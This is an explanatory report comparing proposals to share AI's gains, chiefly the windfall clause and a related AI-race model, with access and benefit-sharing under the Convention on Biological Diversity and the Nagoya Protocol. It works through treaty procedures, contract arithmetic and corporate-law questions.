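# AI benefit-sharing proposals and the record of access and benefit-sharing in biodiversity law

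## What is benefit-sharing, and how does biodiversity law arrange it?

Benefit-sharing means passing on part of the gains from a resource or technology to people who would not otherwise receive them. In biodiversity law, a 1992 treaty established the principle that a company that develops a product from another country's plants, animals or microbes should give that country a share of what it gains. Since 2020, researchers have proposed that AI companies, or the states where they work, similarly share profits, computing resources or the use of advanced AI with the rest of the world.

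An AI company that adopts a windfall clause makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. A drug company that wants to study a foreign plant signs a contract promising the plant's home country a percentage of any profit from a resulting drug. Both companies commit before the money exists, and it may never exist. The country can demand a share because the drug company needs its permission to use the plant. Under windfall clauses as usually proposed, nobody has that leverage over the AI company, which binds itself without receiving anything from the recipients in exchange.

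Biodiversity lawyers call their system access and benefit-sharing, or ABS: a user gets permission to use genetic resources and in return shares the benefits.

### The bargain of 1992

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in May 1992, and it now has 196 parties, including the European Union. Its objectives are to conserve biological diversity, to use it sustainably, and to share the benefits from genetic resources fairly. Genetic resources are material from plants, animals, microbes or other organisms that contains functional units of heredity and has actual or potential value. Examples include seeds and soil bacteria.

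Article 15 of *The Convention on Biological Diversity* (CBD Secretariat) sets the rules on access. It recognizes states' sovereign rights over their natural resources and leaves decisions about access to national governments. Anyone who wants access needs the country's prior informed consent, meaning permission given beforehand with knowledge of the intended use, unless the country waives this requirement. Access must also be on mutually agreed terms, a contract between provider and user that sets the conditions of use and the benefits owed. In return, the countries that hold the resources must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses and to avoid restrictions that run against the Convention's aims.

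The provider is the country or community that grants access, and the user is the company or researcher who works with the material. A country can claim benefits if the organism lives there in its natural surroundings, or if the country acquired the material in line with the Convention. For crops that farmers have exchanged across borders for centuries, the country of origin is often impossible to establish. The treaty does not define "user country", and any country can be both provider and user. In the negotiations, though, industrialised states with large biotechnology sectors saw themselves mainly as users, and species-rich developing countries mainly as providers.

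That division explains the bargain, in which species-rich countries gained recognised control over their genetic resources, while richer countries kept access to them and promised benefits, finance and (in Article 16) technology in return. *Unraveling the Nagoya Protocol*, a legal commentary by Morgera, Tsioumani and Buck (2015), describes sharing as central to the political deal. Negotiators meant it both to correct an injustice and to give developing countries an economic reason to conserve their biodiversity.

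The injustice came from an older practice of free collection. Before the Convention, collectors treated wild genetic resources as something close to the common heritage of mankind. Anyone could take samples without conditions, on the expectation that future generations would gain from the research. Morgera and colleagues call this use of the idea arguable. Free access to plants and microbes came without an institution to share the gains, whereas under the law of the sea, common heritage comes with an international institution tasked with sharing them among all states, including those that cannot extract the resources themselves.

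In practice, developing countries gained little. They supplied material for free, while companies elsewhere obtained intellectual property rights over the products and could restrict their use. Colonial powers had already filled their museums and botanical gardens with specimens. Seventeen countries, most of them developing, hold more than 70% of the world's biodiversity, but few of the developing ones had the laboratories to make much use of it.

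Expectations of money also played a part. One estimate from 1999 put the worldwide value of products derived from genetic resources at between 500 and 800 billion dollars. That figure covers finished products, and how much of their value comes from the raw samples is disputed. Morgera and colleagues list weak points in the conservation argument. A provider country can largely spend the money as it likes, and companies can turn to botanical gardens and other collections that acquired their material before the Convention and offer it freely. Evidence that benefit-sharing helped conservation was still "meager" when Morgera and colleagues wrote.

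### From biopiracy disputes to the Nagoya Protocol

The Convention left each country to write its own access law, and few did. By 2007, only 39 countries had legislation that referred to the subject; by 2013, 57 parties had adopted measures. Most industrialised countries were even slower to make their own researchers and companies share benefits. Someone could therefore take a plant out of its home country, with or without permission, and bring it into a country where nobody checked.

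Patent law widened the gap because TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, lets an inventor patent a product that uses a genetic resource without proving that the provider country consented. The patent holder can then enforce the patent in courts at home, but the provider country has to go abroad to enforce its rights over the resource, and it faces considerable legal barriers there.

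Critics called the result biopiracy. The term covered several kinds of conduct: collecting without consent, breaking a contract, patenting something that was not a real invention, or patenting an invention derived from material taken in violation of the provider's rights. Some of this was plainly illegal, but some broke no national law because the country concerned had not passed one. Several provider countries reacted with very restrictive access rules, and critics cited those of the Philippines most often. By then, providers saw few benefits, and researchers faced heavy procedures and the risk of a public accusation.

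Governments first tried voluntary guidance, in the Bonn Guidelines of April 2002. Four months later, leaders at the World Summit on Sustainable Development agreed to launch negotiations on an international regime. The negotiations themselves took six years and nearly failed. Two days before the end of the conference in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010, the most contentious points were still open. The Japanese environment minister, who presided, called a closed meeting with some of the key groups. He then presented a compromise text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, along with a substantial pledge of money, and the parties accepted it. As a result, according to Morgera and colleagues, nobody had time for the usual check of language and legal consistency, and the treaty included some provisions that the parties had never negotiated.

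The Nagoya Protocol entered into force in October 2014 and had 142 parties by March 2026. It sets out what a provider country's procedure must contain. It also requires each party to take measures to ensure that genetic resources used on its territory come with the consent and agreed terms that the provider's law requires, a duty the Convention had left vague.

### One transaction, step by step

Suppose a European food company wants to work with a wild African plant, similar to the example in *Unraveling the Nagoya Protocol*. The treaty sets out the main stages of the process (the text is in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol*, 2025). The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) describes how countries carry out these stages, based mainly on reports from 96 parties.

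The company first finds out whom to ask. Each party names a national focal point, which explains the procedure, and a competent national authority, which grants access or confirms in writing that the applicant has met the requirements. By March 2026, 138 parties had a focal point but only 105 had an authority, so in some countries an applicant can learn the procedure but has no authority to apply to. The company must also find out whether the country requires companies to get its consent. Seventy-four parties reported that they do in all or some cases, and 21 that they have chosen not to. Exceptions also vary. France, for instance, exempts model species that laboratories commonly use.

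The company describes the plant and its intended use in its application. The authority replies in writing, and a favourable reply is the prior informed consent. If an indigenous or local community has an established right to grant access, the government must also take measures aimed at securing that community's consent, or its approval and involvement.

Next the two sides negotiate the mutually agreed terms. The contract may include a procedure for disputes, rules on patents, limits on passing the plant to third parties, and terms that apply if academic research becomes commercial. Palau's law requires fourteen elements in every such contract. Monetary benefits can be a fee per sample, an upfront payment, milestone payments as a product advances, or royalties. The Protocol's annex lists more non-monetary benefits than monetary ones, including training, joint research, shared results and participation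 in product development. The order of the stages varies by country. In Cameroon, consent comes first and lasts one year, during which the applicant negotiates the contract. In Malta, the contract serves as the permit.

The authority then issues a permit as evidence of the consent and the contract, and enters it in the ABS Clearing-House, a public website under the Convention. That entry turns the permit into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate carries a unique identifier and, unless the details are confidential, lists the provider, the holder, the material and whether the use is commercial. A foreign official can read it without knowing the provider's law. Parties reported issuing roughly 24,000 permits, but the website held only 6,269 certificates in March 2026. The gap somewhat overstates the publication backlog, because they also counted export permits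 and permits without agreed terms.

Once the plant reaches a European laboratory, the provider's officials have no powers over it. Checkpoints exist for this reason. They are offices in the user's country that collect information about the consent, the source of the material, the contract and the use. Countries have given the job to patent offices, research funders, border posts and health agencies, among others. South Korea has six checkpoints in different ministries. A checkpoint should pass its information on to the provider's government, but it does not collect money. By March 2026, 65 parties had designated at least one checkpoint, but checkpoints in only 33 of them had received any information from users.

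Payment comes last and depends on the contract. If the company does not pay, the provider must turn to the courts or to arbitration, perhaps in the company's own country. The Protocol requires member countries to offer a legal route for such disputes but does not create a court. The CBD Secretariat writes that commercial uses may take many years or even decades after access to produce benefits.

### What one contract yields

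Ethiopia has reported the terms of one of its contracts, which the CBD Secretariat reproduces: 50,000 dollars upfront, a licence fee of 2,000 dollars a year, and a royalty of 3.5% on net profits. The published summary does not give the plant, the company or the duration, so the ten-year periods used here are an assumption.

Ethiopia receives 2,000 dollars in a year when the product earns nothing. If the product earns a net profit of 1 million dollars that year, Ethiopia also receives a royalty of 35,000 dollars, for a total of 37,000 dollars.

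| Course of events | Upfront payment | Licence fees | Royalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no profit | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Ten years, $1 million net profit each year | $50,000 | $20,000 | $350,000 | $420,000 |
| Ten years of research without profit, then ten years at $1 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | $350,000 | $440,000 |

The last row is probably closer to what would happen with a successful drug. Its total is slightly higher than that of the row above, but the royalties start a decade later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that delay cuts their present value from about 270,000 dollars to about 166,000. The upfront payment is the only large sum Ethiopia can count on, and the royalty does not match it until the company has made more than 1.4 million dollars in net profit.

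The royalty also depends heavily on the words "net profits". If the million dollars were sales, and a tenth of that were profit, the royalty would fall to 3,500 dollars a year. A company can lower the royalty further by assigning more costs to the product, and a ministry on another continent will struggle to check the accounts. A share of sales is easier to verify, but users like it less. Peru set its rate for access to traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales, which would be 150,000 dollars on the same million, and reported that users found this too high. Peru thinks the rate may have contributed to its difficulties in negotiating agreements.

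Ethiopia reported a total of 71,022 dollars in monetary benefits, out of roughly 53 million dollars for all parties. It explained that, because of exchange-rate changes, its figure understates what the contracts were worth at signing. Ethiopian law gives part of such income to the local community and puts the rest into an "Access Fund" for conservation and for promoting community knowledge.

### Rules for the user: the European Union

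A provider's permit has little force abroad unless the user's country helps enforce it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 511/2014* (2014) is the most developed attempt to do this. It requires anyone in the Union who does research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of genetic resources to exercise due diligence. Users must check whether the material left its home country lawfully and whether they are sharing benefits on agreed terms where the law requires it.

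In practice, this means users must obtain the international certificate and any contract terms that matter to later users, keep both, and pass them on with the material. Where no certificate exists, users need the date and place of access, a description of the material, its source, and any permits and contract terms. They must keep these records for 20 years after they stop using the material. If the records leave doubt about legality, users must obtain a permit and agree terms, or stop using the material.

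Authorities ask for a declaration of due diligence when a researcher receives funding for work with genetic resources, and again at the final stage of developing a product. With the second declaration, the user also submits the certificate details or the substitute information. A user without a certificate has to state that agreed terms exist but does not automatically submit the benefit-sharing arrangements, although authorities can ask for further evidence. An official can therefore confirm that a contract exists without knowing what the company owes under it or whether it has paid.

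National authorities also carry out checks, both under a risk-based plan and in response to well-founded complaints, with special attention to concerns from provider countries. Each member state sets its own penalties. Germany has reported several cases in which users could not at first show consent and agreed terms. It imposed fines in two, and in the others the users later produced the documents. Enforcement also depends on provider countries explaining their rules. German authorities had to drop some other cases because the provider country did not answer when asked whether its law applied.

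The regulation has other gaps because it covers only material that users accessed after the Protocol took effect for the Union in October 2014, and only where a party to the Protocol has access rules that apply. It does not cover a specimen that reached a European botanical garden in 1985, for example.

The largest gap in the system is the United States, which is party to neither the Convention nor the Protocol. President Clinton signed the Convention in 1993, but the Senate never approved ratification. An American company that collects plants in Ethiopia still has to obey Ethiopian law there. But once the samples are in a laboratory in Boston, no treaty obliges the American government to run a checkpoint or ask for a certificate. The EU regulation also does not cover what users collect in the United States, which is one of the seventeen most species-rich countries.

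### Sequence data and the limits of a system for samples

Even with physical samples, the link between provider and product is easily lost. Morgera and colleagues describe a university researcher who obtains consent for academic work on an African plant and publishes the results without mentioning the country of origin or the contract. Two years later a food-industry scientist reads the article, gets a specimen from a botanical garden in their own country, and develops a very successful product, perhaps without ever learning that the contract existed.

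Users of digital sequence information (DSI) do not even need to get a sample from a botanical garden. DSI is the term treaty negotiators use for genetic sequence data and related data, which anyone can copy without touching the organism. It covers at least DNA sequences, but the parties adopted the term without settling what else it includes, such as data on proteins. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that scientists routinely deposit sequences in open databases, and that industries from pharmaceuticals to cosmetics have used these for free, with many firms making large profits.

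The duty to ask permission applies to genetic resources, which are defined as material containing functional units of heredity, and a text file of a genetic sequence contains no such units. Many provider countries have argued that using the sequence is still using the resource, since the information is what gives the sample its value, while many user countries have read the treaties as covering only physical material. A provider can try to settle the matter by contract, either forbidding the collector to publish sequences or attaching conditions to their use. But the contract binds only the people who sign it, not others who download a published sequence, and the provider can no longer withhold a sequence that is already public.

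Even if everyone agreed that downloads should count, it would be hard to say who should receive the money. A researcher designing an enzyme or a vaccine may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and the final product may contain no exact copy of any of them. Related species on different continents often carry nearly the same gene, so several countries could claim to be its source. Negotiating consent and a contract for each sequence would cost far more than most sequences are worth, and it would burden scientists in poorer countries who rely on the same open databases. For this reason, the parties to the Convention moved towards a shared fund for DSI. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 to take payments from companies without tracing each sequence to its country of origin.

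## What would a windfall clause commit an AI company to?

Under a windfall clause, a company would owe almost nothing until it earned profits on a scale that no company has yet reached, whereas the Cali Fund asks companies to pay out of their existing business. The idea appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed it into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which they wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University. OpenAI, one of their funders, also employed O'Keefe.

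O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI may come to do much of the world's paid work, with most of the income going to the shareholders of a few companies. People elsewhere could lose their jobs, and poorer countries could lose the chance to grow by offering cheap labour. Taxes on the companies would mainly help citizens of the countries where they are based. O'Keefe and colleagues think this outcome is unlikely but plausible enough to prepare for. They also expect companies to promise to share the money more readily while it is still hypothetical.

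### What counts as a windfall

A company that signs the clause makes a contract with a distributor, an organisation that will receive the money and pass it on. The amount the company owes for a given year depends on its profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in that year. O'Keefe and colleagues set the rough threshold for a windfall at annual profits of 1% of GWP, and found no company in history that had reached it. They count the whole corporate group's profits before income tax.

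An earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), described a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI. The formula in both versions omits that condition and depends only on the size of the profit. Nobody would have to work out which part of a company's income came from AI, so the clause avoids the kind of argument over origins that sequence data caused in biodiversity law.

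The clause covers money only. A signatory keeps control of its AI and does not have to let anyone else use it.

### The formula

O'Keefe and colleagues call the formula the windfall function and set six aims for it:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today might look modest in a much richer world.
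- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
- **Pre-windfall commitment:** companies start paying small sums before they reach a windfall. This gives the distributor practice, and it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant the promise to be binding.
- **Incentive alignment:** a company that earns more always keeps more.
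- **Competitiveness:** signatories can still compete with companies that have not signed.

*The Windfall Clause* offers, as a proof of concept, one possible formula that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit.

| Slice of profit, as a share of GWP | Share of that slice owed | How O'Keefe and colleagues explain the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Almost every company stays here |
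| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | About what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | Slightly below the American corporate tax rate |
| Above 10% | 50% | Little room for competition would remain |

A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP owes nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1% of the next 0.9 points, and 20% of the last point. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profits. In general, a company with profits of *p* percent of GWP, where *p* is between 1 and 10, owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP. The rate on an extra dollar of profit jumps from 1% to 20% at the windfall threshold, but the total owed rises without a jump, from 0.9% of profits at the threshold to about 18% when profits reach 10% of GWP.

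In the paper's second example, which uses 2010 prices, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects GWP to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It pays 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in total in 2018.

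In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to leave the first bracket. It made about $111 billion, or 0.13% of GWP, and would have owed about $250 million under the formula. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing.

Nvidia, the chipmaker that is now the most profitable AI business, has not signed a windfall clause, but under one it would owe about 1.4 billion dollars a year, by this report's own calculation. It earned a net income of 65.3 billion dollars in its latest quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Four such quarters would make 261.2 billion, or roughly 0.22% of GWP if GWP is about 120 trillion dollars, a round figure assumed here. That share falls in the second bracket, as it would for any GWP between 26 and 261 trillion, so Nvidia would owe 1% of the 141 billion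 above the first threshold. The actual bill would be somewhat higher, because O'Keefe and colleagues count profit before tax and net income is measured after it. On the same GWP assumption, a windfall would be 1.2 trillion dollars, about 4.6 times what Nvidia earns now.

### May directors make such a promise?

Directors of an American company must act in the company's interest, so a shareholder could object that signing a windfall clause gives away the owners' money. O'Keefe and colleagues address this objection mainly under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there follow the business judgment rule, under which they rarely second-guess directors who act in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. Gifts to charity must also be reasonable, and the courts have used the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10%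 of a year's taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, a company paid for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. The courts let the gift stand, although an objecting shareholder valued it at 15% to 17% of net income.

Payments under the clause could well exceed 10%. *The Windfall Clause* argues in reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Zuckerberg later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. A salary of that size would have been absurd in 2005, but the options were a reasonable reward then because they might have ended up worthless.

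O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost using their 2060 example. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning such profits, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, would give an expected cost of about $1.08 billion.

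The choice of method matters much less than how likely and how near the windfall is. Here is the same calculation, by the authors' method, with other values for both:

| Years until the windfall | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 (the authors' case) | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 20 | $5.9 billion | $59 billion |
| 10 | $17 billion | $170 billion |

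The legal argument for signing weakens quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. A board that saw a one-in-ten chance of a windfall within a decade could hardly describe the promise as an ordinary charitable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this, writing that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent" and calling the project time-sensitive. They also treat a company's willingness to sign as evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. That helps a signatory accused of boasting about its prospects, but the companies most likely to owe money have the weakest legal case for signing.

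Two things could help a windfall clause survive a shareholder challenge. First, the benefits of signing may grow along with the cost, because a company close to a windfall faces a greater risk of voter anger, new taxes or seizure of its assets. Directors who signed to reduce that risk could still say that they acted in the company's interest. Second, shareholders in Delaware normally have three years from the signing of the contract to bring such a claim, and later payments do not restart that period. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor. A promise made early could therefore be quite safe from shareholders by the time it became expensive. However, no court has ruled on a windfall clause, and judges might treat something so new differently.

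They also think the promise would bind the company itself. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as publicising the company's gifts, the clause becomes an ordinary contract. Even without such duties, American courts often enforce pledges to charities, though California and New York require someone to have acted in reliance on the pledge.

### Ways out of the promise

A signatory would have strong reasons to look for loopholes because so much money would be at stake. It could book the profits in a subsidiary, but the contract can cover the whole corporate group. It generally could not legally pay everything out to shareholders first, because a company must set aside what it owes before it pays dividends.

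A signatory could also sell its AI business to a company that has not signed. Suppose the business is worth 3 trillion dollars and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders with 1 trillion. The clause would also apply to the sale price, which counts as profit. If the company sold the business for 2 trillion, shareholders would keep only about a third of that, less than the 1 trillion they would have kept without selling. They should therefore refuse any price below 3 trillion, and at that price the distributor loses nothing.

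Defining "profit" looks like a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a company could hold its profits down through unnecessary capital spending, and leave the accounting rules for reinvestment to later work. Ethiopia's royalty on net profits has a similar weakness. A windfall distributor would at least deal with a very visible company that probably publishes audited accounts, and the distributor could take the GWP figure from the World Bank. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider using a company's stock market value instead of its profits. Managers would find that harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but the company could then owe money in a year when it earned nothing.

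A company that owes hundreds of billions would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might outspend the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts in countries with reliable enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company win a lawsuit. They admit that these measures would not be enough if the rule of law broke down.

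Signing a windfall clause could also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, since investors may prefer companies that have made no such promise. The authors' best answer is to let signatories pay in non-voting shares. A company could then raise money by selling new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. This would protect those investors, but the clause's recipients would be paid only after them. The authors call for careful economic analysis and concede that if a clause cannot avoid perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

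### Why not a tax?

Many critics would prefer that governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would often be more legitimate and easier to enforce, but they defend the clause on mostly practical grounds. According to the 2019 paper, campaigners need to persuade individual companies rather than political majorities. Revenue from a national tax would also mostly stay in that country, while the clause could send money abroad. The clause and a tax can coexist, and they would let a fair global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one.

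*The Windfall Clause* also considers other remedies. American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly won without misconduct. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and give everyone a vote, but the shares would be very expensive and boards could block the purchase. A universal basic income could be one use of the money, but the paper argues against making it the only one, since some health programmes appear to do more good per dollar than cash.

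Under a windfall clause, the company would still decide what its AI does and who may use it. O'Keefe and colleagues say they sympathise with people who object to this, but they leave the question of control to others.

### Would rival companies sign?

A company that signs a windfall clause alone takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether rivals would all sign together, using a mathematical model that built on an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

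In the race, each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a company dislikes losing. When *e* is 0, a company does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

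When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A windfall clause makes losing less bad, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some degree. Let *t* be the share that the winner gives away, and *d* the companies' dislike of the donations, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader in the example then raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 despite the promised donation, because disaster is much less likely.

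Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to pay. Signing then makes sense for a company whenever it prefers a race in which all have signed to one in which none has. In the base case, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 do not yet know who is ahead. Both gain by pledging the entire prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4, because each can expect an average payoff of only about 0.58 without a clause. If the winner gives everything away, neither company has a reason to cut corners, so safety is complete and each gets 1 − *d*.

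Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or there is more enmity between them. Companies are also often more willing to sign when they already know who is ahead. The researchers conclude that companies would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed early.

That conclusion seems too optimistic, because a company with a big enough lead would choose full safety even without the clause. It would then be better off without the clause unless it valued the donations as highly as its own profit. Under the model's own assumptions, the lead is that large about 56% of the time in the base case. Companies may well sign before they know who is ahead, but more often than not the eventual leader would want to get out, and the clause would still depend on courts to enforce it.

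The pledges are also much larger than those O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Under their illustrative brackets, the company that earns 5 trillion dollars gives away about 10% of its profits. In the example above, with *d* still at 0.2, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety level only from 0.4 to about 0.44, so a clause could raise a lot of money without making the race much safer.

The model also assumes that exactly one company wins, that a disaster hurts all companies equally, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Companies choose their safety levels once and cannot renegotiate. Bova and colleagues list several winners, repeated negotiations and competitors other than companies as topics for later research.

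### Who would receive the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to use the money effectively, answer for its decisions and give people around the world some say. They also want companies to find the arrangement attractive enough to sign. They sketch three possible distributors but do not choose between them.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants for whatever improves human welfare most, on the advice of experts in fields such as public health and economics. To guard against corruption, several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefits their own country. An outside body would have the right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. One worry is that the most cost-effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, so people elsewhere might get nothing and object. A suggested remedy is to give each country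 a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population.

**The Windfall Trust** would make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could pay out money or invest it for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. It might also buy the company, which would return some of the money to the company's investors. If the trust paid out all 488 billion dollars from the 2060 example to ten billion people, each would get about 49 dollars a year.

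**The AI for Good Fund** would fund teams that use AI to advance the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health or infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could sit on its board. The company could help with the work and earn goodwill from it. It could also pay part of its debt in services if a team asked for them, which would raise the question of how to price them.

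All three sketches leave the hardest decisions for later, including how much each country gets and who appoints the people in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues expect those decisions to take up much of any real negotiation.

### The precedents, and one from genetics

To show that the clause is less strange than it sounds, O'Keefe and colleagues collect precedents from three areas.

The first is corporate giving. In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies in an informal "5 percent club" gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. Google promised about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes when it went public in 2004. Newman's Own, a food company, gives all its profits to a foundation. OpenAI had recently capped its investors' returns.

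An older case comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits on uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

As an example from public policy, "The Windfall Clause" points to sovereign wealth funds, through which governments invest oil income and other surpluses. These funds held more than 8 trillion dollars when the paper was written, including over 1 trillion in Norway's fund. The paper also mentions contracts for sports stadiums that American cities help pay for, which sometimes give the public a share of the gain if the owner later sells the team at a large profit. The term "windfall clause" was used earlier in connection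 with such contracts.

The last group comes from personal philanthropy. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge make a non-binding promise to donate more than half their wealth. The Founders Pledge legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give away part of what they earn when they sell their shares.

The report leaves out biodiversity law. Neither its two appendices nor its 385 endnotes mention the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Nagoya Protocol. The closest reference is a note that includes environmental treaties among the causes the AI for Good Fund might later support. The omission matters because most of the report's precedents are gifts, or public money that a government already controls. The stadium contract is the closest to access and benefit-sharing, since the city provides something first and gets a share of an uncertain gain in return. O'Keefe and colleagues do remark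 that the public has paid for much of the research and education behind AI, and that it seems appropriate for the public to recoup some of this, but they do not develop the remark into an enforceable claim.

Genetics offers another precedent that they do not mention. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of genetic researchers, issued a statement on benefit-sharing. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the committee recommended that profit-making entities give, for example, 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian efforts. The committee also held that everyone should share in the benefits of genetic research, including people who took no part in it.

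The committee's members explained their reasons in *Science* (Berg, Cantu and colleagues 2000, *Genetic Benefit Sharing*). They argued that humans share 99.9% of their genes and owe one another a share in goods such as health. They compared the genome to the sea and outer space, which international law treats as common to all. They also thought sharing benefits would answer concerns about exploitation where a powerful company profits from people who supply research material.

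They preferred a voluntary approach for reasons that biodiversity negotiators would recognise. Profits may come many years after the research and go to a different company, so it is hard to design a specific mechanism. The industry was also not yet profitable, and members of its American trade association had lost a combined 5 billion dollars in the previous year.

HUGO's figure would require more from today's companies than the windfall clause does. At its current rate of profit, Nvidia would give between 2.6 and 7.8 billion dollars a year, compared with about 1.4 billion under the clause's illustrative brackets. The brackets would require more than HUGO's figure soon after a company reaches a windfall. Once its profits pass about 1.12% of GWP, it would owe more than 3% of them, the top of HUGO's range.

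Little seems to have come of the request. Berg and colleagues named one company, Newfound Genomics in Canada, that was already giving 1% of its net profits to a charitable trust. They proposed no contract, no organisation to collect the money and no way to check who had paid. The statement was not legally binding, and neither was UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which also called for benefit-sharing. *The Human Genome Organisation* lists later statements by HUGO's committee on other subjects, including gene therapy, genomic databases and stem cells. There appears to be no public count of the companies that adopted the 1% to 3% figure, so it is unclear how much money the statement raised, if any.

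## What else has been proposed for sharing AI's gains, and what has been adopted?

The windfall clause covers only money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a wider range of options, in which companies and governments could share the resources used to build AI, the use of finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

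### Computing power, cheaper access or cash

Developers need huge amounts of computing power to train and run advanced models, and the United States and China control far more of it than any other country. Countries could set up a shared pool of computing power, as they pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, the research laboratory near Geneva. The pool's managers would give computing time to developers who meet agreed criteria, such as building something for people in poorer countries. For example, a team in Kenya could train a model for a language that commercial models handle badly.

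Computing power is of limited use without data, electricity, a good internet connection and engineers. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat networks and affordable devices as groundwork for the other kinds of sharing. Engineers can also be hard to keep, because they often leave the country where they trained. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

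Companies could also charge less for their AI in poorer countries. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income in even the richest country the World Bank classes as low-income. Netflix and Amazon's cloud business already vary their prices by region because it makes them more money. AI companies had less reason to do so, because some were reportedly losing money already and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. No leading developer had tried regional pricing when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

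A group of governments could set up a fund that buys shares in AI companies and chipmakers and pays out the dividends internationally. Dennis and colleagues adapt this idea from a British proposal for an "AI growth bond". The fund would gain value as AI companies did, which is probably when AI would be disrupting the most jobs, so it would work as a kind of insurance. It could also start paying out long before any company earned 1% of gross world product. But governments would first have to find the money to buy the shares, the same objection that O'Keefe and colleagues raised against a public fund in their windfall report.

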